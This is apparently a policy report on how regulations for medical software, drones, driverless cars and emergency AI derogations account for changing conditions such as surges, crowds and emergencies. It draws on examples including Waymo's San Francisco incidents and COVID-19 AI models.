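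Rule 11 is the main rule for software. Software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It moves to class IIb if those decisions may cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they may cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

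Rule 11 mentions time only in the words "immediate danger", and it does not mention probability. The consultancy Cite Medical criticises the omission of probability in *Using the IMDRF Classification to Apply Rule 11*. It argues that because only the severity or permanence of the harm counts, some non-critical programs may end up in class III, probably including software that schedules medical procedures.

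Rule 11 is less sensitive to a surge because it classifies software by the harm its decisions could cause. An uncaught error is far more likely to cause serious harm on the crash day than on an ordinary day, but if the harm could be death, the software is in class III on both. A program intended for such decisions is therefore subject to class III requirements all year.

The drawback is that little software escapes the heavier duties. Gleiss Lutz, a German law firm, says virtually no medical device software is in class I under the current wording. Official guidance, which is not binding, softens this somewhat. A version published by the European Commission has an annex on using the IMDRF's matrix under the Regulation, and a June 2025 revision made no substantive changes, according to Sobande (2025), in *European Revision of Primary Software Guidance (MDCG 2019-11 Revision 1)*.

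The Commission proposed amending Rule 11 in December 2025. According to the regulatory affairs society RAPS, a Commission official said the aim was to match software classes better to clinical risk and avoid classifying software too high. Lawyers disagree about the likely effect. A&O Shearman's *Medical devices EU Commission proposes MDR and IVDR revision* says significantly more software could move to class I, while Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* says the amendment largely confirms that almost all medical software belongs in class IIa or above. The proposal was still before the European Parliament in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

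The outcome also affects the AI Act, because software moved to a class that requires no outside check would no longer count as high-risk under the Act's product route. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the list of product laws on which that route depends.

### What happens when staff or beds run out?

A doctor might be treating a patient who was already in hospital with pneumonia when the trains collided. The doctor uses a program that lists treatment options from clinical guidelines. The FDA gives this type of program as an example of software that can fall outside device regulation. The doctor has ten minutes to compare the list with the guidelines on an ordinary morning, but only one minute on the night of the crash, when the ward is full and colleagues have been called away.

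The doctor now cannot review the basis for this program's recommendations, which is the FDA's reason for regulating urgent software. But the program's legal status does not change, because the provider intended it for decisions that are not time-critical. In several of its examples, the FDA relies on the expectation that the clinician will have enough time. The patient is also no sicker than before, so the program stays in the same cell of the IMDRF's matrix and the same class under Rule 11.

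A provider that advertised the program for overwhelmed hospitals might get a different answer in the United States. The FDA has not defined "time-critical", and its reasoning applies equally whether the urgency comes from a patient's illness or from the number of patients waiting. But the urgency in its examples comes from the patient's condition, as with strokes, sepsis and heart attacks, and it never mentions a shortage of staff.

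A shortage of beds affects a system's classification even less. The FDA treats software that indicates whether to send a stroke patient to a major stroke centre as a device, whether or not the centre has room. The hospital's bed planner may not be a medical device, since the IMDRF excludes software for workflow tasks such as scheduling visits. If its provider sold it for choosing which critically ill patients get a bed, it would probably be in category III, the second highest, because triage drives clinical management. The same code could therefore be classified differently, but only if the provider described it differently.

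The IMDRF nearly addresses this problem in a 2025 example about software that relieves pain. The software may be riskier for patients who cannot take other pain relief than for those who use it alongside medication, because the first group has no alternative if it fails. If a hospital ran out of painkillers, the second group would have no alternative either, but the risk assessment would still be based on the provider's description of them as having medication.

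### Why regulators rely on intended use

Medical software causes harm mostly by giving wrong information, and the danger depends on what people use that information for. The IMDRF therefore ties risk to a specific intended use. A clear statement of that use also lets regulators work out what evidence to expect, which patients a study should include and what the instructions must cover.

The IMDRF acknowledges that safety also depends on how heavily users rely on the software's output, whether they can spot errors and how the software compares with existing care. It left most of these factors out of its categories because a statement of intended use cannot capture them all. Software is also copied widely, often beyond the provider's control, and no provider can know in advance how many nurses each hospital will have on a given night.

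These are good reasons to set pre-market duties by intended use, since a provider cannot repeat its testing whenever a ward fills up. They are weaker reasons to keep in-use duties constant, because the hospital knows how many staff and beds it has. It could require a second signature or stop using a program when nobody has time to check it. Emergency use authorisation, which lets the FDA permit unapproved products in a declared emergency, does not adjust in-use duties to urgency, because it relaxes the conditions for supplying a product.

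Better design could close part of the gap. The IMDRF tells providers to consider reasonably foreseeable use, extra mental workload and the workarounds that users invent. A careful provider could therefore test its software with hurried clinicians, even though the results would not change the software's category. But this advice applies to medical devices, so it does not cover a bed planner that falls outside that definition.

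A provider could also use the space for contraindications in the IMDRF's model statement of intended use to warn against using the program when clinicians have less than a certain time per patient, or when beds are so scarce that the output would decide who gets one. Hospitals would then know the limits before a disaster. But such a warning would add no duty to test the program for use in a shortage, and a hospital that obeyed it would have to stop using the program on the night of the crash, whether or not its doctors would do better without it.

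## How do rules for drones and driverless cars account for changing conditions?

Rules for drones and driverless cars depend far more on operating conditions than the medical rules do. In Europe, a drone operator's duties grow with the number of people under the flight path. The same aircraft can need little more than the operator's own declarations for one flight and a full aviation certificate for another. In California, a driverless car may drive itself only in conditions its maker has declared in advance. Since July 2026, police officers, firefighters and emergency dispatchers there have also had the power to order a whole fleet away from an emergency.

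### How the people below set a drone's risk level

The EU sorts drone flights into three categories: "open" for the least risky, "certified" for the riskiest and "specific" for those in between. Operators in the specific category must assess a flight's risks beforehand. Under Article 11 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), they must consider the drone's size, the population density below it and whether it will fly over an assembly of people.

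Drone rules account for changing conditions mainly through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency sets out the current version in its *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). The method is meant to keep deaths on the ground below one per million flight hours, so that drones endanger bystanders no more than crewed aircraft do.

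The operator first finds the flight's ground risk class. The drone's largest dimension and top speed determine the column of the official table, and the population density determines the row. These are the classes for the three smallest sizes:

| People per square kilometre | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area with no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
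| Fewer than 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Fewer than 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Fewer than 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Fewer than 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Fewer than 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| More than 50,000 (crowds) | 7 | 8 | Outside SORA |

The density limit rises tenfold from one row to the next, and the class rises by one. The operator must use the density of the most populated part of the flight area, including a buffer zone where a failing drone might come down. The speed is the fastest the drone can fly, even if the operator plans to fly slowly, because a drone that is out of control may fly faster than planned.

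Mitigations can then lower the class. An operator can subtract one or two points if buildings shelter most of the people below, but not when flying over a large outdoor crowd. Restricting when and where the drone flies can also lower the class by one or two points, as can a parachute or another way of softening the impact. Using observers to watch the ground can lower it by one. As a rough check, each point should correspond to a 90% cut in risk.

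The operator also finds an air risk class, from a to d, which reflects how often the drone would meet crewed aircraft. The ground and air classes together determine the flight's specific assurance and integrity level (SAIL), from I to VI. Either ground class 7 or air class d alone is enough to put the flight at SAIL VI. If the ground class is still above 7 after mitigations, the operator has to change the plan or move to the certified category.

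The SAIL determines how strictly the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, covering areas such as training, maintenance and aircraft design. For an objective at the low level, the operator generally only declares that it complies. At the medium level it normally must also provide evidence, and at the high level the authority or a body it designates verifies compliance.

### One drone, two flights

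Suppose a surveyor's drone makes two flights beyond the pilot's sight. The drone is 1 metre across and has a top speed of 25 metres per second. The first flight is over land with fewer than five people per square kilometre, and the second is over a festival crowd. The air risk is class b on both flights, and the surveyor claims no mitigations.

| | Empty land | Crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Ground risk class | 2 | 7 |
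| SAIL | II | VI |
| Crew training | Low | High |
| Operating procedures | Medium | High |
| Safe recovery from human error | Nothing to show | High |
| Design standard for essential parts | Nothing to show | High |
| All 17 objectives | 6 with nothing to show, 10 low, 1 medium | 17 high |
| Proof that the design is safe | Designer's statement, if the authority accepts it | Type certificate from EASA |

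A type certificate is the approval that conventional aircraft designs need. The surveyor can't get one in an afternoon, so in practice the rule keeps the drone away from the crowd. A parachute that received the full two points would lower the ground class to 5 and the SAIL to IV. EASA would then have to verify the design but would not have to issue a type certificate, and 13 of the 17 objectives would fall to the medium level.

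The operator works out the level before take-off, and the duties do not change during the flight. An authorisation that covers several places must meet the requirements for all of them. SORA therefore resembles a rule based on the worst foreseeable conditions, except that it considers only the flights the operator plans. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, the tier depends mainly on how the provider describes the product. If hospital software had a scheme like SORA, the hospital would assess its own crisis plan, and the software company could sell one product for both ordinary days and disasters.

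The method depends on knowing how many people are below the drone, which is harder than it looks from the table. EASA has published a population map for SORA based on the 2021 census, which shows where people live. EASA acknowledges in its guidance that such maps can treat commercial and recreational areas as unpopulated even if they are crowded for part of the day. For example, a sports ground might appear empty on the map during a match.

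The scale of the map matters too. *SORA 2.5 and the population density problem*, by the consultancy Egis, reports a drone operator's finding that finer maps can inflate the density and raise the SAIL unnecessarily. Suppose 100 people live in one building with nobody else nearby. The building's square has 10,000 people per square kilometre on a map with 100-metre squares, but 2,500 on a map with 200-metre squares. The surveyor's drone would be in class 6 on the first map and class 5 on the second, which could decide whether it needed a type certificate. EASA suggests a square size for each flight height. If the closest map that an authority can designate is finer, EASA's guidance calls for smoothing it to the suggested size.

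Crowds near the flight area also matter, because a drone might fly out of it. Operators must have a way to find out about large scheduled gatherings within a kilometre. On the surveyor's first flight, a gathering of more than 40,000 people nearby would raise the required level of safeguards for keeping the drone inside the area from low to medium, and one of more than 400,000 would raise it to high. EASA warns that special events can also make assumptions about air traffic wrong. An unscheduled event such as a train crash, for instance, might bring rescue helicopters into airspace that is normally empty. EASA wants operators and authorities to develop a system that alerts operators to local changes.

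### The operational design domain

The main concept in rules for driverless cars is the operational design domain, meaning the stated conditions in which an automated driving system is built to work. These may include road type, weather, traffic and time of day. The definition comes from *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, part of a set of rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted in April 2026.

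Before a company can put its cars into service, California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires it to specify this domain and certify that the cars cannot drive themselves outside it. The company must also list common conditions that the cars cannot handle reliably and describe how the cars react to them. A person might take over, or the car might continue to a safe place and stop. The usual last resort is a "minimal risk condition", in which the car comes to a stable stop to reduce the risk of a crash.

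The DMV can shrink the domain much more easily than a company can enlarge it. A company that wants to drive in a new area or on a new type of road must apply to the DMV and normally complete at least 25,000 test miles. But the DMV can restrict a fleet immediately if it finds an imminent hazard, which it defines as an operating condition likely to cause severe injury before an investigation can finish. The company can ask for a hearing, but the restriction stays in force in the meantime.

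In November 2026, the DMV used this power to order the robotaxi company Waymo to stop driving on California's freeways. KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reports that the order followed encounters with construction zones on Highway 101. The DMV restricted only the conditions that worried it and let the cars keep using other roads.

### The San Francisco power cut

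On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. It affected up to 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several Waymo cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains why some of the company's driverless cars added to congestion during a large power cut. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed and some were left waiting for an answer. Waymo said that it had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was young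 and that they had worked in smaller power cuts.

Waymo had therefore designed its cars to handle dark traffic lights. The problem was the number of dark lights, which a description of what one car can do at one junction would not capture. A hypothetical example shows how quickly a power cut can overwhelm the remote staff who help the cars. Suppose a fleet has 600 cars, each of which asks for help once every ten hours, and the staff can answer 300 requests an hour. They normally receive 60 requests an hour, a fifth of what they can answer. If a power cut makes each moving car ask once an hour, the queue grows until about 300 cars are stuck, each waiting about an hour for an answer. The queue stops growing only because stuck cars do not make new requests.

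Each request might be sensible on its own. Stopping is also usually the safest choice for one car that can't determine how to proceed, but it is unsafe for a city if hundreds of cars stop on the same evening and block fire engines.

Waymo paused its service while city officials were urging people to stay off the roads. It told the cars to pull over, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Afterwards it began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for emergency crews. The software change should shorten the queue, but partly by relying less on human checks during an emergency. Whether that is safer depends on how often the remote workers had been catching mistakes, which Waymo did not publish. It also did not say how many cars got stuck, so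 the failure rate cannot be calculated from the 7,000 successful crossings.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after robotaxis handled a blackout badly, regulators should require proof that the cars would cope with an earthquake. An earthquake could damage roads and phone networks as well as the power supply, so a fix that only alerts cars to power cuts would not be enough.

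### Emergency geofencing

Section 38751 of California's Vehicle Code lets emergency officials draw a virtual boundary, called a geofence, around an incident and order driverless vehicles to leave or avoid the area (Counsel Stack, *California § 38751*). These officials include dispatchers, police officers and other first responders. The law took effect on 1 July 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* (2026) gives the same date for the matching DMV rules.

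An emergency is a sudden, unexpected event that requires immediate action to protect life, health, property or essential public services. The official identifies the area, for example by a street address or coordinates, and says how long the order will initially last. That period must be based on a reasonable assessment of the emergency, and an official can extend it if necessary. The law does not limit how long the order can last or how large the area can be.

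Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must "issue direction to its fleet to leave or avoid the area identified". The deadline applies to sending the instruction, and the cars may take longer to leave. California DMV's announcement, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), sounds stricter. It says that cars inside the zone must exit, no others may enter, and violations can lead to restrictions on a company's permit. But the final rules follow the statute. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the department changed its definition of the avoidance area after commenters objected that the draft went further than the law.

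On 4 July, three days after the law took effect, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the crowds leaving a fireworks display in San Francisco's Presidio. Some ran out of power and needed towing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). If officials had sent a geofencing message at that point, Waymo could have met the deadline even though its cars could not move. An earlier message might have kept more cars out of the area.

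Before an agency can send these messages, it must also give the company notice, and the company then has 30 business days to provide the information the agency needs. An agency that first gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August. In the meantime, emergency officials can still call the company, which must answer within 30 seconds, and the person who answers must be able to immobilise a car or have it moved.

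In mid-July, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked for statewide standards for driverless vehicles during major events and emergencies, as ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports. A fireworks display shows the gap in the existing rules, since the crowd is dangerous to drive into but hardly "sudden" or "unexpected". Several Waymo cars also stalled when the city's streets flooded in November, according to Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026), which relays a local blog.

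### What would work for software that ranks people?

These schemes work best when the condition that changes the duties is easy to measure or look up, such as the number of people per square kilometre or the type of road. "Emergency" is a vaguer term, but under the geofencing law an official decides whether there is one and gives the company a place and a duration. Unlike the company, the official does not lose fares when the cars stop.

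A hospital could copy parts of this. It can count its free beds and the patients per nurse, and could decide in advance that its bed-planning tool needs extra safeguards once either figure passes a set limit. It should also check that the safeguards will work when everyone needs them at once. On the crash day in the earlier example, the tool informed 120 decisions. If a second doctor had to spend five minutes confirming each one, the checks would take ten hours of a doctor's time, and patients might wait for signatures as the cars waited for remote workers.

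The fallback is much harder for the hospital to copy. A grounded drone cannot fall on anyone, and a car parked out of the way poses little danger. But if the hospital switches off its tool, somebody must still choose who gets the last bed. Patients are safer only if the doctors choose better without the predictions, and the limited evidence on that is mixed.

A driverless car can usually detect that it has left its permitted area, but hospital software has no similar way to detect that its use has changed. The bed tool receives the same patient records whether a manager is planning the rota or a doctor is choosing between two patients. The hospital could block access to the predictions during a crisis, but a doctor might already have read them.

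SORA's arithmetic does not transfer well to tools that rank patients for hospital beds either. A falling drone is about equally dangerous to anyone it hits, so counting the people below makes sense. When beds are short, a ranking tool's mistakes often move harm from one patient to another. The number of free beds shows how serious those mistakes could be, but not which patients they would harm. A tool could keep total deaths low while consistently ranking one group of patients too far down.

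It is also less clear who should give the order for a hospital. A firefighter can see both the fire and the cars in the way. The people who know whether a hospital's predictions have become unreliable mostly work there, and they need to fill the beds. A regional health authority would be more independent, but it would rely on those people for information.

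## When do emergencies loosen the rules instead of tightening them?

The drone and geofencing rules mostly add restrictions as conditions get worse. Other laws let officials relax the rules for AI in an emergency, because a useful tool may arrive too late if it has to pass every check first. The EU AI Act contains two such exceptions. The United States has one for medical products and another for AI in federal agencies.

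| | Who decides | Grounds | How long | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: use before the conformity assessment is finished | A national market surveillance authority | Exceptional reasons of public security, life and health, the environment or key infrastructure | A limited period while the assessment is under way | The provider completes the assessment |
| EU: live facial recognition by police | A court or an independent authority | Searches for victims and missing people, imminent threats to life, terrorism, suspects in listed crimes | As long as strictly necessary | The ban applies again |
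| US: emergency use authorisation | The health secretary makes a declaration, then the FDA authorises products | A serious threat, with no adequate approved alternative | Until the secretary ends the declaration or the FDA revokes the authorisation | The product needs ordinary clearance or approval |
| US: federal agency waiver | The agency's chief AI officer | Meeting the requirement would raise overall risk or block critical operations | No end date, but yearly re-certification | The requirement applies again |

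### Use before the conformity assessment is finished

A high-risk system normally needs a conformity assessment before anyone uses it. *Article 46* of the EU AI Act lets a market surveillance authority permit the use of a specific system in its own country while that assessment is still going on. The stated reason, in *Recital 130*, is that quick access to new technology may be crucial for people's health and safety.

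The authority may agree only if it concludes that the system already meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on data, accuracy and human oversight. Article 46 therefore changes the order of the steps but not the standard. This could make the emergency route stricter than the ordinary one for triage software. The provider of a triage tool on the Annex III list can normally assess the tool without an outside check, but under Article 46 it would have to convince a public authority, which would probably ask for much of the same documentation.

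Once the authority has agreed, it must inform the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, the authorisation counts as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission thinks the authorisation breaks EU law, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether it is justified. Article 46 does not suspend use of the system in the meantime.

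In an urgent case, such as an imminent threat to life, police and civil protection authorities can start using a system without prior authorisation and request it during or after the use. On the night of the train crash, a regional civil protection authority could start using new software that ranks casualties and request authorisation the next morning. The hospital is neither a police force nor a civil protection authority, so it would probably need authorisation first, and Article 46 sets no deadline for the answer.

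If the authority refuses a late request, the users must immediately stop using the system and discard all its results. That makes sense for a database search, but it would do little for the casualties if an ambulance had already gone to the wrong person six hours earlier.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act does not cover triage software classed as high-risk because it is a regulated medical device. Only the derogations in medical device law apply to that software. Two triage tools on the same ward could therefore need emergency permission under different procedures.

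No experience yet shows how well any of this works. Article 46 was due to apply from August 2026. The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk requirements but not Article 46, so for now it is an exception to requirements that do not yet apply.

### Live facial recognition by police

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans police from using AI to identify people remotely and in real time in public places, except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find suspects in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

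Suppose the police believe that a bomber caused the train crash and is on the way to another station. They could ask a judge for permission to run software on the station's cameras to find that person. If they used the same software there a day later to look for shoplifters, they would break the law.

Biometric identification that falls outside the ban is generally high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The software in the station therefore moves between banned and high-risk as the circumstances change, but never into a tier with light duties. Almost nothing else in the Act moves between those two categories.

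Even with permission, the police may use the system only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for, and the judge must limit the search to the time, place and people that are strictly necessary. Before any use, the police must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. They may not make a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, based on the system's output alone.

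In an urgent case, the police can start using the system without the judge's permission if they request it within 24 hours. The European Commission's *Recital 35* reserves this for situations in which it is "effectively and objectively impossible" to get permission beforehand. If the judge refuses, the police must stop and delete all the data and results. Registration can also wait, but the Act does not allow this for the rights assessment, so a police force that wants to be able to use the exception in an emergency has to complete the assessment in advance.

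The ban and its exceptions have applied since February 2025, but one safeguard on those exceptions may not apply until December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum explains that two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That check is linked to Article 14, one of the high-risk requirements postponed to the later date. Until then, national law may determine whether two people have to check a match.

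The exceptions have no effect in a country until its parliament adopts them. Sweden's parliament has done so. According to the Riksdag's *Police may use AI for real-time facial recognition*, police there may search for a missing person only if they suspect that the person is a victim of crime. This is narrower than the EU rule and would exclude a passenger missing after an accidental collision. The law was due to take effect on 1 July 2026, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. A German bill for the federal police was less advanced that summer. The Bundestag voted in favour, but too many members had already left for the result to be final, according to Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*.

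A government might also go further than the exceptions allow. The digital rights network EDRi argues in *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary* that laws Hungary passed in 2025 violate the ban.

### Emergency use authorisation in the United States

American law on medical products goes further than Article 46 because it lowers the standard of evidence. The FDA can issue an emergency use authorisation for an unapproved product, or for a new use of an approved one, against a serious or life-threatening disease. The FDA's *FAQs on Emergency Use Authorizations (EUAs) for Medical Devices Related to COVID-19* lists the lack of an adequate, approved and available alternative as one of the conditions. The riskiest medical devices normally need a reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective. In an emergency, the law requires only that it be reasonable to believe a product "may be effective"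 and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its known and potential risks.

The FDA can use this power only after the Secretary of Health and Human Services (HHS) declares that circumstances justify it. The declaration must be based on particular kinds of threat, mainly biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agents and attacks on American forces, so a rail accident would not qualify. The power is still in use, and a declaration by HHS (2026) covering threats to American forces, including firearms and explosives, took effect on 31 August.

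Some duties continue after authorisation. According to the FDA's *Adverse Event Reporting for Medical Devices Under Emergency Use Authorization (EUA)*, the manufacturer generally has to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions within 30 days of learning about them. The deadline is five days if the manufacturer must act to prevent a substantial risk to public health. It also has to contact the agency before changing the product. In effect, the FDA accepts less evidence before use and relies more on what it learns afterwards.

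The COVID-19 authorisations have lasted much longer than the official emergency. The FDA's *FAQs* attribute this to two separate declarations. A public health emergency, which lets HHS make grants and fund research, lapses after 90 days unless the Secretary renews it. The Secretary renewed the one for COVID-19 every three months until 11 May 2023. The declaration behind an emergency use authorisation generally lasts until the Secretary ends it. In March 2023, two months before the public health emergency ended, the Secretary amended the finding that supported the COVID-19 declarations to cover a "significant potential" for an emergency as well as an actual one, and a potential emergency is much harder to declare over.

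On 29 June 2026, the HHS Secretary decided that the circumstances no longer justified emergency use of COVID-19 devices. Their authorisations end on 26 December 2026, more than three and a half years after the public health emergency ended. Authorisations for drugs and biological products end on 29 June 2027, according to Big Molecule Watch's *HHS Sets Timeline to End COVID-19 Emergency Use Authorizations* (2026), which reports that the department cited the wide availability of approved treatments as its reason.

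Even then, not every device has to leave the market. The FDA does not intend to object if a manufacturer continues to distribute a device while it waits for a decision on an ordinary application, provided that the agency accepted the application before the deadline. This avoids a sudden loss of equipment that hospitals rely on, but it also means that a device may stay in use for some time after its emergency permission has ended. (The section on triggering conditions returns to permissions that outlast their cause.)

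### Waivers in American federal agencies

The fourth derogation does not require an emergency. The Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in federal agencies. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. The practices include testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training and human oversight.

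Suppose the crash happened in the United States and the Department of Veterans Affairs ran the hospital. The memorandum classifies a tool by how the agency uses it or expects to use it, and AI for patient risk assessment or treatment is high-impact by default. Once the predictions became a principal basis for deciding who got a bed, the tool would presumably be high-impact, even if a doctor signed every decision. The memorandum also treats a significant change in the context of use as a modification that calls for a new assessment. This approach is closer than the EU AI Act's to a risk tier that changes with operating conditions.

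An agency has to stop using high-impact AI that does not meet the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver. The chief AI officer can waive one or more requirements for a specific system after a written risk assessment. The officer must find that meeting the requirement would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate this decision.

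The officer must also report each waiver to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, reassess it if the conditions of use change significantly, and certify every year that it is still valid. As far as other laws and policies allow, the agency must publish a summary of each waiver and the reasons for it. But the officer can renew a waiver indefinitely, and no outside body has to approve it. The same officer is supposed to "champion" the agency's AI goals, which gives them a reason to see a requirement as an obstacle.

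Agencies can also avoid the minimum practices by running a pilot. The chief AI officer must certify the pilot, and it must be limited in scale and duration, although the memorandum gives no figures for either. People affected should be able to opt out "when possible", but an unconscious passenger would not be able to.

Of the four derogations, this is the only one that openly allows an official to drop in-use duties such as human oversight and monitoring. During a surge, for example, waiving a rule that a second doctor must confirm every bed decision might save lives by freeing that doctor to treat patients. The waiver's other ground is more worrying, because an agency could find human oversight an unacceptable impediment to its operations without showing that dropping it made anyone safer.

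The Federation of American Scientists says the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum, which M-25-21 replaced, also had a waiver process. M-25-21 was still in force in May 2026, according to the policy tracker PolicyRisk. Agencies had until early April 2026 to document that they followed the minimum practices, so waivers have mattered in practice only since then.

### AI in the COVID-19 pandemic

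The pandemic is the main test so far of what happens when regulators relax the rules for medical AI. The FDA authorised at least four AI products for emergency use.

| Product | Authorised | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| ELEFT | May 2020 | Estimated from a heart trace whether the heart was pumping too weakly |
| CLEW | May 2020 | Predicted which intensive-care patients were likely to deteriorate |
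| COVIage | September 2020 | Predicted which hospital patients were likely to deteriorate |
| Tiger Tech COVID Plus Monitor | March 2021 | Looked for signs of infection in people without a fever |

The FDA authorised these products only for narrow purposes. ELEFT was for use when a fuller heart examination was not immediately available or not medically indicated, according to MLO's *FDA issues EUA for heart-dysfunction screening tool using machine learning* (2020). The Tiger Tech monitor was the first COVID-19 screening device based on machine learning. According to the FDA's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Update*, trained staff were to use it after a temperature check, and not for diagnosis. Using it as a test for COVID-19 would therefore have been outside the authorisation.

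All four appear in the FDA's *Other Medical Device EUAs*, a list dated November 2023, six months after the public health emergency ended. For two of them, emergency use was a step towards normal regulation. The FDA cleared CLEW's software through its normal process in early 2021, and in 2024 it cleared a tool for detecting weak hearts, made by Eko, the company that had first obtained the ELEFT authorisation. A place on the list shows only that nobody has withdrawn the authorisation, not that the product helped patients.

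Researchers published far more models than ever reached the FDA, and most of that work was poor. The largest review is *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19*, which Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues first published in the BMJ in April 2020 and updated for two years. The final version covers 606 assessments of models that predicted who would catch COVID-19 or how ill patients would become, including tests of existing models on new patients. The reviewers judged 545 of them (90%) to be at high risk of bias, meaning that flaws in the study probably made the model look better than it was. Only 29 were at low risk. The most common problem was too few patients, which affected two-thirds of the assessments.

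Models also tended to do worse when tested on new patients. On the 0.5-to-1 scale used earlier, they scored between 0.77 and 0.93 in the sounder development studies and between 0.56 and 0.78 in the sounder tests.

The results for medical images were even worse. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19 using chest radiographs and CT scans* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2021) examined the 62 studies, out of an initial 2,212, that passed its quality screening, and concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Some studies compared adults who had COVID-19 with children aged one to five who did not. A model trained on those images could score well by learning to tell adults from children.

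In these reviews, a high risk of bias means that nobody can tell from the study how good the model is, not that the model was harmful. A few models did hold up in well-designed tests, including 4C Deterioration, a British model that predicted which hospital patients would get worse. The reviewers did not assess what the FDA had authorised, so their findings are better evidence of what regulators would have let through without any checks. A hospital that picked a published model at random in 2020 would almost certainly have picked one that nobody had properly tested.

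### Does the emergency justify the lower checks?

Derogations may lead hospitals to use software that has not finished its assessment when its errors do the most damage. In the earlier calculation, expected harm rose 900-fold on the day of the train crash, mostly because each mistake mattered more. The same crash could give an authority grounds to grant the derogation.

The usual defence of loosening the rules in an emergency is that delay also kills. If a tool would save a life each day, 30 more people die during a month of paperwork, and nobody blames the regulator for those deaths. Regulators who take the blame for bad products but not for late ones may be too slow even by their own standards. A related argument is that the alternative to an imperfect tool may be worse. It might be a doctor who has been awake for 20 hours and has to choose between strangers, and whose judgment in those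 conditions is also untested.

Both arguments are sound in principle, and three of the four derogations partly reflect them. The FDA must consider whether an adequate approved alternative exists. A judge deciding on live facial recognition must weigh the harm that would follow if the police did not use it. A federal waiver can rest on a finding that the requirement itself increases risk. The fourth, Article 46, does not expressly require a comparison with what would happen without the system.

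Whether the arguments succeed in practice depends on how many untested tools are any good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good tool prevents 0.36 serious harms a day compared with doctors working alone, and that a bad one adds 0.18. Suppose also that an emergency lasts 100 days and that a 30-day test would separate the good tools from the bad ones perfectly. These are the average results per tool over the whole emergency:

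| Share of tools that are good | Use at once | Test first, then use only the good ones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.6 more serious harms | 2.5 fewer |
| 50% | 9.0 fewer | 12.6 fewer |
| 90% | 30.6 fewer | 22.7 fewer |

Using the tools at once is better only if more than about 63% of them are good. The reviews of COVID-19 models do not show what share were good, since a badly tested model may still work. But if only 29 of 606 assessments were at low risk of bias, a hospital had little reason to believe that the share was above 63%.

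The answer is different when the emergency lasts one night, as after a rail crash. A 30-day test would help only if someone had already done it, and an untested tool would be worth using if the chance that it was good exceeded one in three. The case for skipping the test is therefore strongest in the shortest emergencies, but most of the formal derogations are too slow for those. A hospital could hardly get an Article 46 authorisation between the collision and the arrival of the first ambulance, and an American health secretary would not issue a declaration for a rail accident. The derogations are better suited to emergencies that last for months, when there is usually time for at least a quick test.

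The pandemic also showed that a lower legal standard doesn't have to mean weak evidence. The FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use in December 2020, after trials with tens of thousands of volunteers. In March of that year, it had used the same law to authorise the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine on much thinner evidence. It helped that the FDA was able to revoke that authorisation within three months, in June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

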